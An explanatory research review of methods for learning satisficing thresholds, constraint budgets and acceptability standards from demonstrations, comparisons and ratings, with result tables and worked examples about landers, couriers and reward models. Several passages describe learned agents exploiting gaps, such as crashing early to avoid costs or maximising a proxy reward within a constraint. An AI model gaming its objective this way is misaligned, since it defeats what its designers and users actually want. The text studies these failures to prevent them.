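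Shah and colleagues used harder tasks but mostly artificial demonstrators. They collected 100 demonstrations from a partly trained policy in each of five simulated environments: Lunar Lander, the pole-balancing task CartPole, and three in which the agent makes a robot hop, run or walk. A sixth dataset came from non-expert people playing Lunar Lander with a game controller.

They compared several versions of their method with five baselines: behavioural cloning, GAIL, AIRL, T-REX, and a variant of T-REX that used the same cost features as the new method. GAIL trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, and AIRL is a related form of inverse reinforcement learning. T-REX learns a cost function from ranked demonstrations and then optimises it.

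The table compares the basic online version of focused satisficing with the best baseline in each case. The acceptance score is the rate at which a policy beats demonstrations on every feature, divided by the same rate for a randomly chosen demonstration. A policy that scores 1 does no better than a demonstration picked at random. The return is the total reward under the environment's own scoring.

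| Task | Acceptance score, focused satisficing | Acceptance score, best baseline | Average return, demonstrations | Average return, focused satisficing | Average return, best baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 2.64 | 2.24 (GAIL) | 116 | 198 | 200 (GAIL) |
| Lunar Lander | 1.03 | 0.02 (AIRL) | 113 | 268 | 256 (GAIL) |
| Hopping | 1.63 | 6.40 (GAIL) | 858 | 1,470 | 2,657 (T-REX variant) |
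| Running | 1.93 | 3.99 (GAIL) | 686 | 1,591 | 1,595 (GAIL) |
| Walking | 1.44 | 8.73 (cloning) | 891 | 1,688 | 526 (cloning) |
| Lunar Lander, human players | Not reported | Not reported | 173 | 193 | −75 (cloning) |

Focused satisficing is the more consistent method. Its online version scores above 1 for acceptance on all five artificial datasets, while GAIL scores zero on Lunar Lander and walking, and behavioural cloning scores below 0.2 on everything except walking. It also earns more than the average demonstration on all six datasets, unlike any of the baselines. Optimising an estimated cost function can fail to satisfy people, as T-REX does in CartPole. It keeps the pole up almost perfectly but moves sideways far more than the demonstrators did, so its acceptance score is only 0.04.

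But on three of the five tasks, a baseline has a much higher acceptance score. These scores also limit how high the actual acceptance rates can be. No policy can beat more than 100 per cent of demonstrations, so a score of 8.73 on the walking task implies that a random demonstration beats another at most 11.5 per cent of the time. The online version's score of 1.44 therefore means an acceptance rate of at most about 16.5 per cent. By the same reasoning, its rate on the hopping task is at most about 25 per cent. Beating a demonstration on every feature is sufficient for acceptance but not necessary, so the demonstrator might well accept many of the remaining runs too, though the method's guarantee doesn't cover them.

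A high acceptance score can also go with poor performance. The version with learned features has the highest acceptance score on Lunar Lander, 2.24, but an average return of −269, far worse than the demonstrations. GAIL has the highest acceptance score for hopping and cloning has the highest for walking, but both get lower returns than the average demonstration. Early endings may be part of the reason, since a shorter run has less time to accumulate costs. Human demonstrators need not care about the environment's score, as Shah and colleagues could argue, but the artificial demonstrators were policies trained to increase it.

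On the human dataset, which is the most relevant to learning from people, the online version clearly beat every baseline. It was also the only one of the five versions to do better than the players, as the others had average returns between −487 and 6. The players' own flights had returns as low as −419, and they probably didn't find all of them acceptable. Shah and colleagues reported only returns for this dataset, so we can't tell whether the players would have been satisfied with the learner's landings.

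### Has the agent learned to satisfice?

The flat part of the hinge resembles satisficing. Once the lander's totals are 4 and 3, reducing them to 2 and 1 doesn't lower the subdominance further if the slopes stay fixed. An agent minimising a cost function would still gain from that reduction.

However, the agent can keep searching far past the point where the demonstrator would stop. Suppose the television buyer has a limit of 789 and price is the only feature. To reach zero subdominance, a learner must beat the cheapest demonstrated purchase, which depends more on the buyer's luck than on the limit. With the earlier price distribution, the cheapest of ten purchases would typically cost about 533, and the cheapest of a hundred about 382. Collecting more demonstrations therefore makes the learner more demanding, even though the buyer's limit hasn't changed. Adding the number of visits as a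 second feature would penalise a long search, but the learner would then have to beat both the lowest price and the fewest visits in the demonstrations.

The slopes do not necessarily stay fixed either. The training objective adjusts them and penalizes large ones. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this penalty produces the widest possible margin when the learner can beat every demonstration. In the lander example, totals of 4 and 3 require slopes of at least 0.5 to keep the subdominance at zero. With totals of 2 and 1, slopes of 0.25 are enough, and the penalty halves. The full objective therefore still favours improvement after the agent has beaten everyone. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because Shah and colleagues computed the slopes by a separate formula in their experiments.

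The method's history also suggests that it was designed for a different purpose. Ziebart and colleagues wanted behaviour that is "unambiguously better" than all human demonstrations, and defined a policy's superhuman percentile as the share of demonstrations it beats on every feature. Shah and colleagues use essentially the same share to measure satisficing. Both descriptions can be correct, because someone who accepts their own performance should also accept one that is better in every way. But the calculation does not distinguish "good enough" from "better than anyone". Later work by members of the group emphasises improvement. *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole distribution of the learner's results with the demonstrators' under a range of reward functions. *Stochastically Dominant Preference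 Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to people's preferences and seeks policies that improve outcomes for every user.

Aiming high has an advantage when people disagree. In *Value-Aligned Imitation via Focused Satisficing*, an earlier version of the work, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2024) argued that an agent far more capable than its demonstrators can satisfy people with different objectives at once. The lander with totals of 4 and 3 would please both the pilot who cares about precision and the one who cares about smoothness, without having to tell them apart. The agent behaves acceptably in the ordinary sense without recovering a threshold or the rule that adjusts it.

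This method is less useful to a designer who wants a threshold to limit optimisation. Requiring the agent to do well on every listed feature discourages it from sacrificing one for another, as T-REX did in CartPole. But it doesn't protect features missing from the list, and the agent that crashes early to save costs exploits such a gap. Holding the agent to the best demonstrations also pushes it harder to exploit gaps than the demonstrators' own, lower thresholds would.

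After training, the designer has a policy, a set of slopes and the original demonstrations. The support demonstrations show whose results still influence the policy, but there is no number for how far from the pad a pilot would tolerate landing. This is a problem when the task changes. If the lander gets heavier, the old totals may be impossible to beat, and the designer can't tell how far short of them a flight could fall and still be acceptable. Shah and colleagues avoid the issue by comparing runs only with demonstrations of the same task, and in Lunar Lander they kept the terrain and the initial push the same. A rule such as "touch down at no more than two metres per second" could still apply to the heavier craft, but the learner would have to recover it from the demonstrations as an explicit constraint.

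## Learning constraints and their budgets from demonstrations

A limit of two metres per second on landing speed is a constraint. Researchers usually write such limits into a constrained decision process, in which every action has a cost as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost and d is the budget, the largest expected cost that the constraint allows.

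A budget of zero gives a hard constraint, which means the agent must never incur any cost. For the landing rule, a designer can assign a cost of 1 to any landing faster than two metres per second and set the budget to zero. A positive budget gives a soft constraint, which has to hold only on average. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a limit of 3 units of energy. A hard constraint applies that limit to every run, while a soft constraint permits a run that uses 5 units if other runs use few enough to keep the average at or below 3.

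Suppose a courier earns 10 euros per delivery and can make up to 30 deliveries a day. On 16 per cent of deliveries, the courier finds nowhere legal to stop and has to double-park. If each instance of double-parking counts as 1 against a budget of 4 a day, a courier who wants to earn as much as possible will make 25 deliveries, because 25 × 0.16 = 4.

A fine would affect the courier differently from the budget. With a fine of 100 euros each time, a delivery costs the courier 16 euros in fines on average. At 10 euros per delivery the courier stays at home, and at 20 euros the courier makes all 30 deliveries. Under the budget, the courier makes 25 at either rate. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that when people obey the same constraint in two tasks with different rewards, there may be no single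 penalty that explains their behaviour in both. This is a reason to learn a limit separately from the reward if the limit will be reused in a new task.

### Inferring a constraint from what people avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers an unknown constraint from the behaviour of someone who obeys it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with two bridges. A simulator rewards an agent for reaching a goal quickly, and the lower bridge is the quickest route. In the real world a lion sits on that bridge, so the demonstrator takes the upper one. The simulator doesn't include the lion, but the learner can infer from the detour that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

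Scobee and Sastry turned this intuition into a calculation in 2020. In their model, a demonstrator never chooses a forbidden route and chooses each permitted one with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If the rewards are −4 for the lower bridge and −6 for the upper one, a demonstrator who is free to use both takes the upper bridge about 12 per cent of the time. The probability of three trips in a row over the upper bridge is then about 0.0017. If the lower bridge is forbidden, that probability rises to 1, which makes the data about 590 times more likely. Their algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that raises the likelihood of the data most.

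That method needs a list of separate situations and actions, and a known model of the environment. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that estimates whether each action is allowed, so the method could handle robots with continuous movements. They also found that the learned constraints transferred to agents with different bodies or rewards, which an imitated policy can't easily do. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) extended the likelihood approach to soft constraints by learning a cost for each transition. Gaurav and colleagues then learned soft constraints of the kind defined above, which limit the expected total cost.

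Most of these methods share a loop:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current guess about the constraint. At first there is no constraint, so the policy takes the lower bridge.
2. Revise the cost function so that it gives high costs to what the policy does and low costs to what the demonstrator does. The lower bridge becomes expensive.
3. Repeat until the policy behaves like the demonstrator.

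In Gaurav and colleagues' version, the revision step looks for the cost function that solves

$$\max_c\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi} J_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_E)\le d$$

where Π is the set of policies found so far and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The step raises the cost of the cheapest policy in the set as far as it can while keeping the demonstrator within the budget.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the loop ends with a policy that produces the same runs as the demonstrator, if no other policy earns the same reward. The practical algorithm simplifies the revision step and loses this guarantee, although it still converged in their experiments. Even the idealised version may not recover the demonstrator's constraint, because many different cost functions could rule out every policy the loop finds that earns more than the demonstrator.

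The loop also takes the reward as known. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers make this assumption for identifiability, because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Someone who takes the upper bridge may be avoiding a lion or may like the view. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that constraints also make rewards harder to infer. When a constraint is actively limiting the demonstrator, a learner can infer less about the reward from their behaviour, even if it knows the constraint.

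### Two reasons the budget is hard to learn

In the revision step, d is a constant. The learner adjusts the cost function to fit the budget and never adjusts the budget itself. Gaurav and colleagues justify this in a footnote: multiplying the cost function and the budget by the same number gives an equivalent constraint. The courier's choices show why. Here are two versions of the constraint, one with every cost and the budget doubled:

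| Deliveries a day | Cost of 1 each time, budget 4 | Cost of 2 each time, budget 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3.2, allowed | 6.4, allowed |
| 25 | 4.0, allowed | 8.0, allowed |
| 30 | 4.8, not allowed | 9.6, not allowed |

Both versions allow and forbid the same things, so a courier would make 25 deliveries under either, and a learner couldn't tell them apart from any demonstration. A learner can also shift the budget, for example by starting each day's cost at −4 instead of 0 and setting the budget to 0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats both the cost function and the threshold as unknown, then sets the learned threshold to 0 "without loss of generality".

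A budget of 4 is meaningful on its own only if the cost has known units, such as the number of times a day that a courier double-parks. A cost function learned by a neural network has no such units.

Known units don't solve the other problem, which is that people might not use their whole budget. Suppose the learner watches a courier make 20 deliveries a day and double-park 3.2 times a day on average. If the courier obeys the constraint, the budget d must be at least 3.2. But if there was only enough work that month for 20 deliveries a day, a courier with a budget of 3.2, a budget of 10 or no budget would have done the same.

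The learner can find the exact budget only if the constraint was binding, meaning that it stopped the courier from earning more. Optimisation theory expresses this with a multiplier λ, which measures how much extra reward the demonstrator could gain from a slightly larger budget:

$$\lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_E)-d\bigr)=0$$

The product is zero, so if λ is positive, the demonstrator's cost must equal the budget. If there was work for 30 deliveries, raising the budget by 1 would have let the courier make 6.25 more deliveries and earn another 62.50 euros. The multiplier λ is then 62.5, so the budget d must be 3.2. A courier with a budget of 4 would have made five more deliveries. This assumes that the courier was trying to earn as much as possible.

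Sampling error makes even the lower bound approximate. If the learner watches for 40 days and each delivery independently has a 16 per cent chance of ending in double-parking, an observed average of 3.2 has a standard error of about 0.26, so the true average could be from about 2.7 to 3.7. The learner also has to know whether the limit applies to the average or to each day. If the courier double-parks six times on one Friday, a daily limit must be at least 6, but a limit on the average could still be 3.2.

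A single budget may not describe the demonstrator. In Liu and colleagues' example of cars merging on a motorway, the acceptable gap between cars shrinks in slow, heavy traffic and grows in bad weather. A learner that pooled all the recordings would get a single gap that is wrong for most conditions.

### Fixing the number by hand

Most methods have the designer set the budget. Anwar and colleagues take it as given. They study hard constraints, for which the budget should be zero, but their network's output never reaches complete certainty that an action is allowed, so a budget of exactly zero would rule out every policy. They use a very small value instead. Gaurav and colleagues fix the budget in advance, and the learned costs adapt to it.

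Fixing the budget before learning the costs does little harm, since each has meaning only relative to the other. Choosing a cut-off for a network that has already learned its scores is riskier. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) trains a network to give scores near −1 to states that the expert visited and near +1 to states that only the learner's own policy visited. It counts a state as unsafe if the score reaches a cut-off, set at 0.6 for a simulated drone, 0.4 for a car and 0.3 for a pendulum. Raising the cut-off permits more states even though the evidence is unchanged. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) likewise fixes a cut-off of 0.5.

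*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another option, which replaces the comparison with a budget. A network directly estimates whether a whole run is feasible, so there is no separate number that a designer could read or change.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, make the budget an input to the trained policy. Their agent tracks a budget as it acts and considers only actions that would still let it keep future costs within that budget. One policy can therefore serve any budget, though someone or something still has to supply the number. If a learner revised its estimate of the courier's limit from 3.2 to 4, the designer could enter the new number without retraining the agent.

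Inverse optimisation is the older problem of inferring the missing parts of an optimisation problem from its solution. According to *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters* (2018), the large majority of earlier papers on inferring constraints instead estimated only the "right-hand side", which corresponds to the budget, and took the rest of the constraint as known. This is easier because known costs fix the scale. It suggests that a designer who wants a learned budget should specify what to count and let the learner estimate how much of it people accept.

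### Learning to be safe without a constraint

If the budget is so hard to identify, a learner might do better to ignore it. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) takes this approach with an algorithm called SafeQIL, which estimates how likely each state is to be one that people visited. The agent learns from the task's reward in familiar states but receives a penalty instead in unfamiliar ones. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than what a person did in a similar state.

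They tested it on four simulated robot tasks that contain hazards. For each task they recorded 40 demonstrations by people using a keyboard, none of which incurred any cost. The table compares SafeQIL with SAC, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, and VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over explicit constraints. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Task | People | SAC | VICRL | SafeQIL |
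| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a goal | 11.4, 0 | 27.5, 49.2 | 21.9, 63.0 | 5.3, 34.2 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3, 0 | 58.8, 392.2 | 26.3, 5.5 | 27.1, 29.3 |
| Press buttons | 14.1, 0 | 19.5, 299.3 | −14.1, 34.7 | −3.8, 70.1 |
| Push an object | 7.5, 0 | 1.5, 245.4 | −9.1, 55.8 | −0.6, 57.2 |

SafeQIL cut costs by between 30 and 92 per cent compared with SAC, but its costs were still far above the human demonstrators' zero. It also earned less reward than they did on every task except circling. VICRL was much safer than SafeQIL at circling, for nearly the same reward. It was also safer on the button-pressing task, but it failed to do the task. The results for buttons are especially uncertain, since SafeQIL's average cost of 70 had a standard deviation of 73 across three training runs.

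We can infer almost nothing about the budget d from these demonstrations. An average cost of zero shows only that d is at least zero, so the people might have tolerated an occasional collision or none. In the goal task, they also earned less than half as much reward as SAC. Caution could explain the difference, but so could limited keyboard skill or satisfaction with a modest score.

### Estimating a limit from a single run

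Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, do estimate the number. In their simplest experiments, the learner knows the form of the constraint but not its limit. For two of the simulated robots, the constraint is a barrier and the limit is its position along a line. The learner first uses a demonstration to build a model of how the robot moves. It then searches for the limit that best explains why the demonstrator didn't do better, using the multiplier condition above, which requires that the demonstrator was either exactly at the limit or within it and unaffected by it.

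The table gives the estimates from one demonstration per robot. ICSDICE is an earlier method that also trains on additional runs, some of which may violate the constraint.

| Robot | True limit | Zhang and colleagues' estimate | ICSDICE estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 | Not tested |
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.0484 | Not tested |
| HalfCheetah | −3.0 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt | −3.0 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

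Two of the four estimates are excellent. The swimmer's is about 21 per cent too high, and the ant's barrier is off by almost one unit. Zhang and colleagues link the ant's error to a demonstration that fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less well. Since the method requires the demonstration to satisfy the estimated limit, the ant apparently never went beyond −2.05. The method seems to have treated the ant's closest approach as the barrier, which is like inferring that a courier who double-parks 3.2 times a day has a budget of 3.2.

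When the form of the constraint is also unknown, the method represents it with a neural network and trains the network on simulated alternatives to the demonstration. The method makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions, predicts the results with its model, and keeps the runs that would have earned more reward than the demonstration. If the demonstrator was optimal, each of these runs must break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it. The network therefore learns to give these runs high costs without anyone having to carry out an unsafe run.

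In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. The methods' scores had different scales, so the researchers marked the highest-scoring 15 per cent of each map as unsafe. The comparison therefore tests how well each method locates unsafe regions, but not how well it determines their size. A harder test used five simulated robots and the learned network's own cut-off of zero. Policies trained with their method's constraints spent 35 to 97 per cent fewer time steps in violation than those trained with ICSDICE. With a four-legged robot, violations fell from 88 to 3 per 1,000 steps, and reward fell by about 10 per cent.

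The argument about imagined runs fails if the demonstrator is a satisficer. Someone who has done well enough leaves better options untried even though nothing forbids them, and the learner will mark those options as unsafe. Yang and Sibai warn that their own method will similarly learn a constraint stricter than the real one if the expert departs from the assumed objective for reasons other than safety.

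### What other tasks and chosen questions add

Watching people who want different things can reveal whether a limit is binding. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, CoCoRL, does this without being given anyone's reward function. It works because any random mixture of two policies that satisfy a set of budgets also satisfies them, since the mixture's expected costs are averages of theirs.

Suppose one courier averages 4 instances of double-parking and 1 minute of speeding a day, while another averages 1 and 5. If both obey the rules, an agent that copies each of them half the time will average 2.5 and 3, and must also be within the limits. The learner can't be sure about a policy that averages 4 and 5. The limits might be 4 for double-parking and 5 for speeding, in which case it is allowed. But there might also be a single combined limit, such as

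$$4\times\text{double-parking}+3\times\text{speeding}\le 19$$

Both couriers reach this limit exactly, but the new policy scores 31. A third courier who averaged 4 and 5 would rule out the combined limit.

CoCoRL permits only mixtures of the demonstrated policies, or policies with the same expected feature totals as those mixtures. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest set that can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. The set's boundaries give both the costs and the budgets in terms of features the designer chose, so the scale isn't arbitrary. However, the set can be too restrictive. If every courier double-parks at least once a day, CoCoRL may exclude a policy that never does, because it doesn't assume that less double-parking is better.

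More demonstrations expand the permitted set. If the demonstrators are optimal and their rewards are weighted sums of the features, each ends up at a corner of the true safe region, and with enough variety the learner eventually sees every corner that matters. Seeing them all may take many demonstrations, because the number of corners can rise steeply with the number of features. The safety guarantee doesn't require optimal demonstrators, but satisficers who never go near the corners could leave the permitted set too small, however many the learner watches.

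Where the rewards are known, additional tasks help in a similar way. Each demonstration shows that the states it passes through are allowed, and a person with a different destination passes through different states. Yang and Sibai build on an earlier algorithm that recovered tighter constraints from several tasks than from one. They also cite a proof that, under suitable conditions, an ideal learner of this kind finds both the failure states and all the states from which failure is unavoidable. For a car heading towards a wall, these include every position and speed from which it is too late to brake. The learned limit therefore depends on the car's brakes and could be wrong for a heavier vehicle, even if the rule "don't hit the wall" is the same.

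A learner needs fewer demonstrations if it can choose which tasks are demonstrated. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents an algorithm that chooses where demonstrations start and end. The demonstrators take the shortest path around an obstacle the learner can't see, and only the points where the path touches the obstacle reveal its boundary. The algorithm keeps a range of guesses about the boundary, finds the place where it is most uncertain, and picks a start and a destination on either side so that the shortest path is likely to touch the obstacle there.

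After a few rounds with a simulated wheeled robot, this method misclassified 0.04, 0 and 0.44 per cent of test points for three obstacles. With randomly chosen starts and destinations, the figures were 2.1, 0.9 and 5.1 per cent. For a simulated drone, errors fell from 5.8 to 0.8 per cent. The method works on the same principle as offering a shopper prices close to their estimated limit. But the demonstrations came from an optimiser that actually took the shortest path. A person might leave a comfortable gap around the obstacle, and the learner would then draw the boundary in the wrong place.

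Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make a related improvement by choosing where the agent should explore its environment. They define the set of all constraints compatible with an expert's behavior, and bound how much exploration their algorithms need to estimate costs accurately.

### A limit is not an aspiration

Even if the learner correctly infers that couriers accept at most 4 instances of double-parking a day, an agent trained with this constraint will still make 25 deliveries, because it maximises its earnings within the limit. If the reward is a poor proxy for what people want, the constraint blocks only those ways of exploiting it that increase the quantity the constraint limits. A satisficer also needs a threshold on the reward.

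The same formalism can express one. Let A be the aspiration level for the total reward. A satisficing agent looks for any policy that meets two conditions:

$$J_r(\pi)\ge A\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

The designer can write the aspiration as a budget by treating forgone reward as a cost. The courier can earn at most 300 euros a day, so an aspiration of 200 euros is a budget of 100 euros in forgone earnings. The designer then has to remove the reward from the objective, for instance by replacing it with a constant so that all policies meeting both conditions count as equally good. If the reward stays in the objective, the agent will make 25 deliveries as before and the aspiration will change nothing.

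With A at 200 euros and d at 4, any number of deliveries from 20 to 25 is acceptable. The designer can leave the choice open or add a secondary objective. If that objective were to double-park as little as possible, the agent would make 20 deliveries. If A were 260 euros, the agent would need 26 deliveries and would double-park 4.16 times on average, so no policy would meet both conditions. The agent would then need something like Selten's retreat variable to determine which threshold to relax.

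Demonstrations give a lower bound on one threshold and an upper bound on the other. If a courier double-parks 3.2 times a day and is content with earning 200 euros, then the double-parking limit d is at least 3.2 and the earnings threshold A is at most 200. A detailed record can also give a lower bound on A. If the courier kept working after earning 190 euros and went home after earning 200, then 190 was not enough. Each time a person carries on, they in effect refuse what they have so far, and a list of purchases doesn't record such refusals.

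But the learner can draw this conclusion only if it knows that the courier stopped because of the money. The courier may have reached a limit on double-parking, or simply been tired. All three explanations predict 20 deliveries a day, so the learner needs the conditions to change, as it did to tell the two television buyers apart. Suppose that the pay per delivery doubles in one month, and that in another month the city adds loading bays, so that the courier has to double-park on only 8 per cent of deliveries:

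| Why the courier stops after 20 deliveries | Deliveries when pay doubles | Deliveries with more loading bays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2 instances of double-parking are the limit | 20 | 30 |
| 200 euros is enough | 10 | 20 |
| 20 deliveries are tiring enough | 20 | 20 |

The two changes together separate the three explanations, at least in the first few days, before the courier gets used to the new conditions.

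An inverse learner that assumes a maximising courier would wrongly infer from the second row that a budget of 3.2 caused the early finish under the original conditions. If pay doubled, it would predict 20 deliveries and earnings of 400 euros, whereas the real courier would go home after 10 deliveries. An agent trained on this mistaken constraint would also stop at 20 deliveries under the original conditions and look like a satisficer, but it would earn as much as it could as soon as pay rose or parking became easier.

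CoCoRL doesn't assume that the demonstrators are maximising, but it doesn't recover their aspiration level either. If earnings were one of its features and couriers earned between 180 and 220 euros a day, it would keep the agent's earnings within that range. An agent maximising its earnings would then aim for 220, making the highest earner's result the standard for everyone.

Natural experiments like a change in pay may be rare, and it is often easier to ask people whether a result was good enough. Some methods for learning constraints already use similar questions. For example, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) combines comparisons between two outcomes with yes-or-no judgements of whether a single outcome is harmless.

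## Learning what is acceptable from ratings and comparisons

When developers ask people to judge an AI system's behaviour, they usually ask which of two outputs is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains that they do this because a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can often confidently pick the better of two. Comparisons alone can't supply a threshold, however many a learner collects, because someone who prefers answer A to answer B may think that both are excellent or that both are useless.

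### Why comparisons have no zero point

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, raters should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices. Adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, but doubling the gap between A and B would raise the predicted preference for A to 88 per cent. A learner can therefore infer from comparisons how far apart the answers are, but not how good any of them is.

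The problem is worse when there are many questions. Raters normally compare two answers to the same question, so the learner could add 5 to the score of every answer to a medical question, subtract 5 from every joke, and fit the data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model's zero level as arbitrary for each prompt. A trained network does give definite scores, but their overall level depends on how the network happens to generalise, not on the raters' comparisons. A threshold of 3 might therefore let through poor medical advice and block good jokes.

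### Adding a yes-or-no judgement

A learner can fix the zero point if raters also judge whether answers are acceptable. Suppose comparisons have given four answers scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a rater who judges each answer separately accepts the ones that scored 2 and 3. The learner can then estimate the threshold T much as it estimated the television buyer's price limit. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that the rater accepts an answer, with the answer's score in place of A's and T in place of B's.

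T fits best when the predicted number of acceptances equals the actual number. With two acceptances, T is 1.5. T would be about 2.9 if the rater had accepted only the best answer, and about 0.1 if the rater had rejected only the worst. If the original scores had been 100 to 103, two acceptances would have put T at 101.5, and each answer would have been the same distance above or below it as before. The learner can then subtract T from all the scores, so that zero means "just acceptable".

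Four accept-or-reject judgements give only a rough estimate of T, with a standard error of about 1.1. If 25 raters with the same threshold each judged all four answers, the standard error would fall to about 0.23. The learner also needs both acceptances and rejections. If the rater accepts everything, the best fit pushes T down without limit, just as a list of purchases without refusals puts no upper bound on a buyer's price limit.

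Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, collect the same information in one step by letting the rater choose A, B or neither. They set the score of "neither" to zero. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often people choose it than reject everything. Here is an example with 100 raters for each of two questions:

| Question | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both | Score of A | Score of B |
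| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 66 | 22 | 12 | 1.70 | 0.61 |
| Second | 15 | 5 | 80 | −1.67 | −2.77 |

For both questions, three-quarters of the people who chose an answer chose A, so a model trained only on comparisons would treat the questions alike. The rejections show that both answers to the first question are acceptable and neither answer to the second is. Rho and Lee expect the standard itself to vary between questions, because they expect people to tolerate small errors more readily in a story than in a factual answer. Their model doesn't estimate that standard separately, because it learns only how far each answer is above or below it.

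Machine-learning engineers often rebalance a dataset in which one label dominates, but doing so here would make the zero point wrong. If they resampled the second question's data until rejections made up 40 per cent instead of 80, A's score would rise from −1.67 to 0.12 and the model would count it as acceptable. Rho and Lee therefore warn against rebalancing. They also note that annotators for one public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, could mark both answers as invalid, but its creators removed those cases before training. The removed cases were the only judgements that could have located a threshold.

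Raters may also reject answers for reasons unrelated to quality. *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit* (2020) points out that giving the outside option (choosing nothing) a constant value amounts to assuming a fixed threshold of acceptability. It instead proposes a model in which people are more likely to choose nothing when no option is clearly the best. If raters behave this way, they could reject both answers more often when the two are similarly good than when one is good and the other is bad. Asking about each answer separately avoids this.

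### Why more candidates need a higher threshold

Rho and Lee tested their method on a small language model meant to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They simulated the raters by adding random noise to a sentiment classifier's scores. A common way to use a reward model is to generate many answers and return the one with the highest score. On 1,000 prompts, the reward model approved 104 unacceptable answers when the language model generated one answer per prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers raised that number to 210, even though average quality improved. A larger set is more likely to include a bad answer that the reward model badly overrates, and choosing the highest score favors such answers.

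They therefore raise the threshold as the number of candidates grows. For difficult prompts, they find the threshold at which the best of N answers is no more likely to pass than a single answer is to score above zero. If 5 per cent of single answers score above zero, for example, the threshold for the best of 16 is a score that only about 0.3 per cent of answers reach. In their experiment, this method gave thresholds of 0.60 for 16 candidates and 0.75 for 32. The system generated 16 answers, stopped if the best one passed, and otherwise generated another 16. This reduced wrongly approved answers from 210 to 63, but average quality fell slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466.

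The simulated raters' standard stayed the same throughout. A learner can therefore estimate people's threshold correctly and still need a stricter one, because its scores contain errors and it searches through more options than the raters did. With the threshold left at zero, the same procedure stops at the first batch that contains an apparently acceptable answer. This made it about 22 per cent faster on average, but it lets more bad answers through.

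### Ratings with several grades

People can give grades instead of a yes or a no. In ratings-based reinforcement learning, which White and others introduced in 2024, people watch short clips of an agent's behaviour and sort them into grades such as "bad" and "good". A network predicts the reward at each step, and the learner adds up these rewards over each clip. It then rescales the totals so that the lowest in the batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

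The learner sets the boundaries between grades by counting. If people called three clips out of ten good, the boundary goes between the third and fourth highest totals. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability that a clip with rescaled total R belongs to grade i as

$$Q(i)=\frac{e^{-k(R-b_i)(R-b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-b_j)(R-b_{j+1})}}$$

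where b_i and b_{i+1} are the lower and upper boundaries of the grade and k represents the rater's confidence. With two grades and a boundary at 0.6, a clip at 0.6 is equally likely to be good or bad. A clip at 0.7 is good with a probability of 52 per cent if k is 1 and 73 per cent if k is 10. Training changes the predicted rewards until these probabilities agree with the grades people gave.

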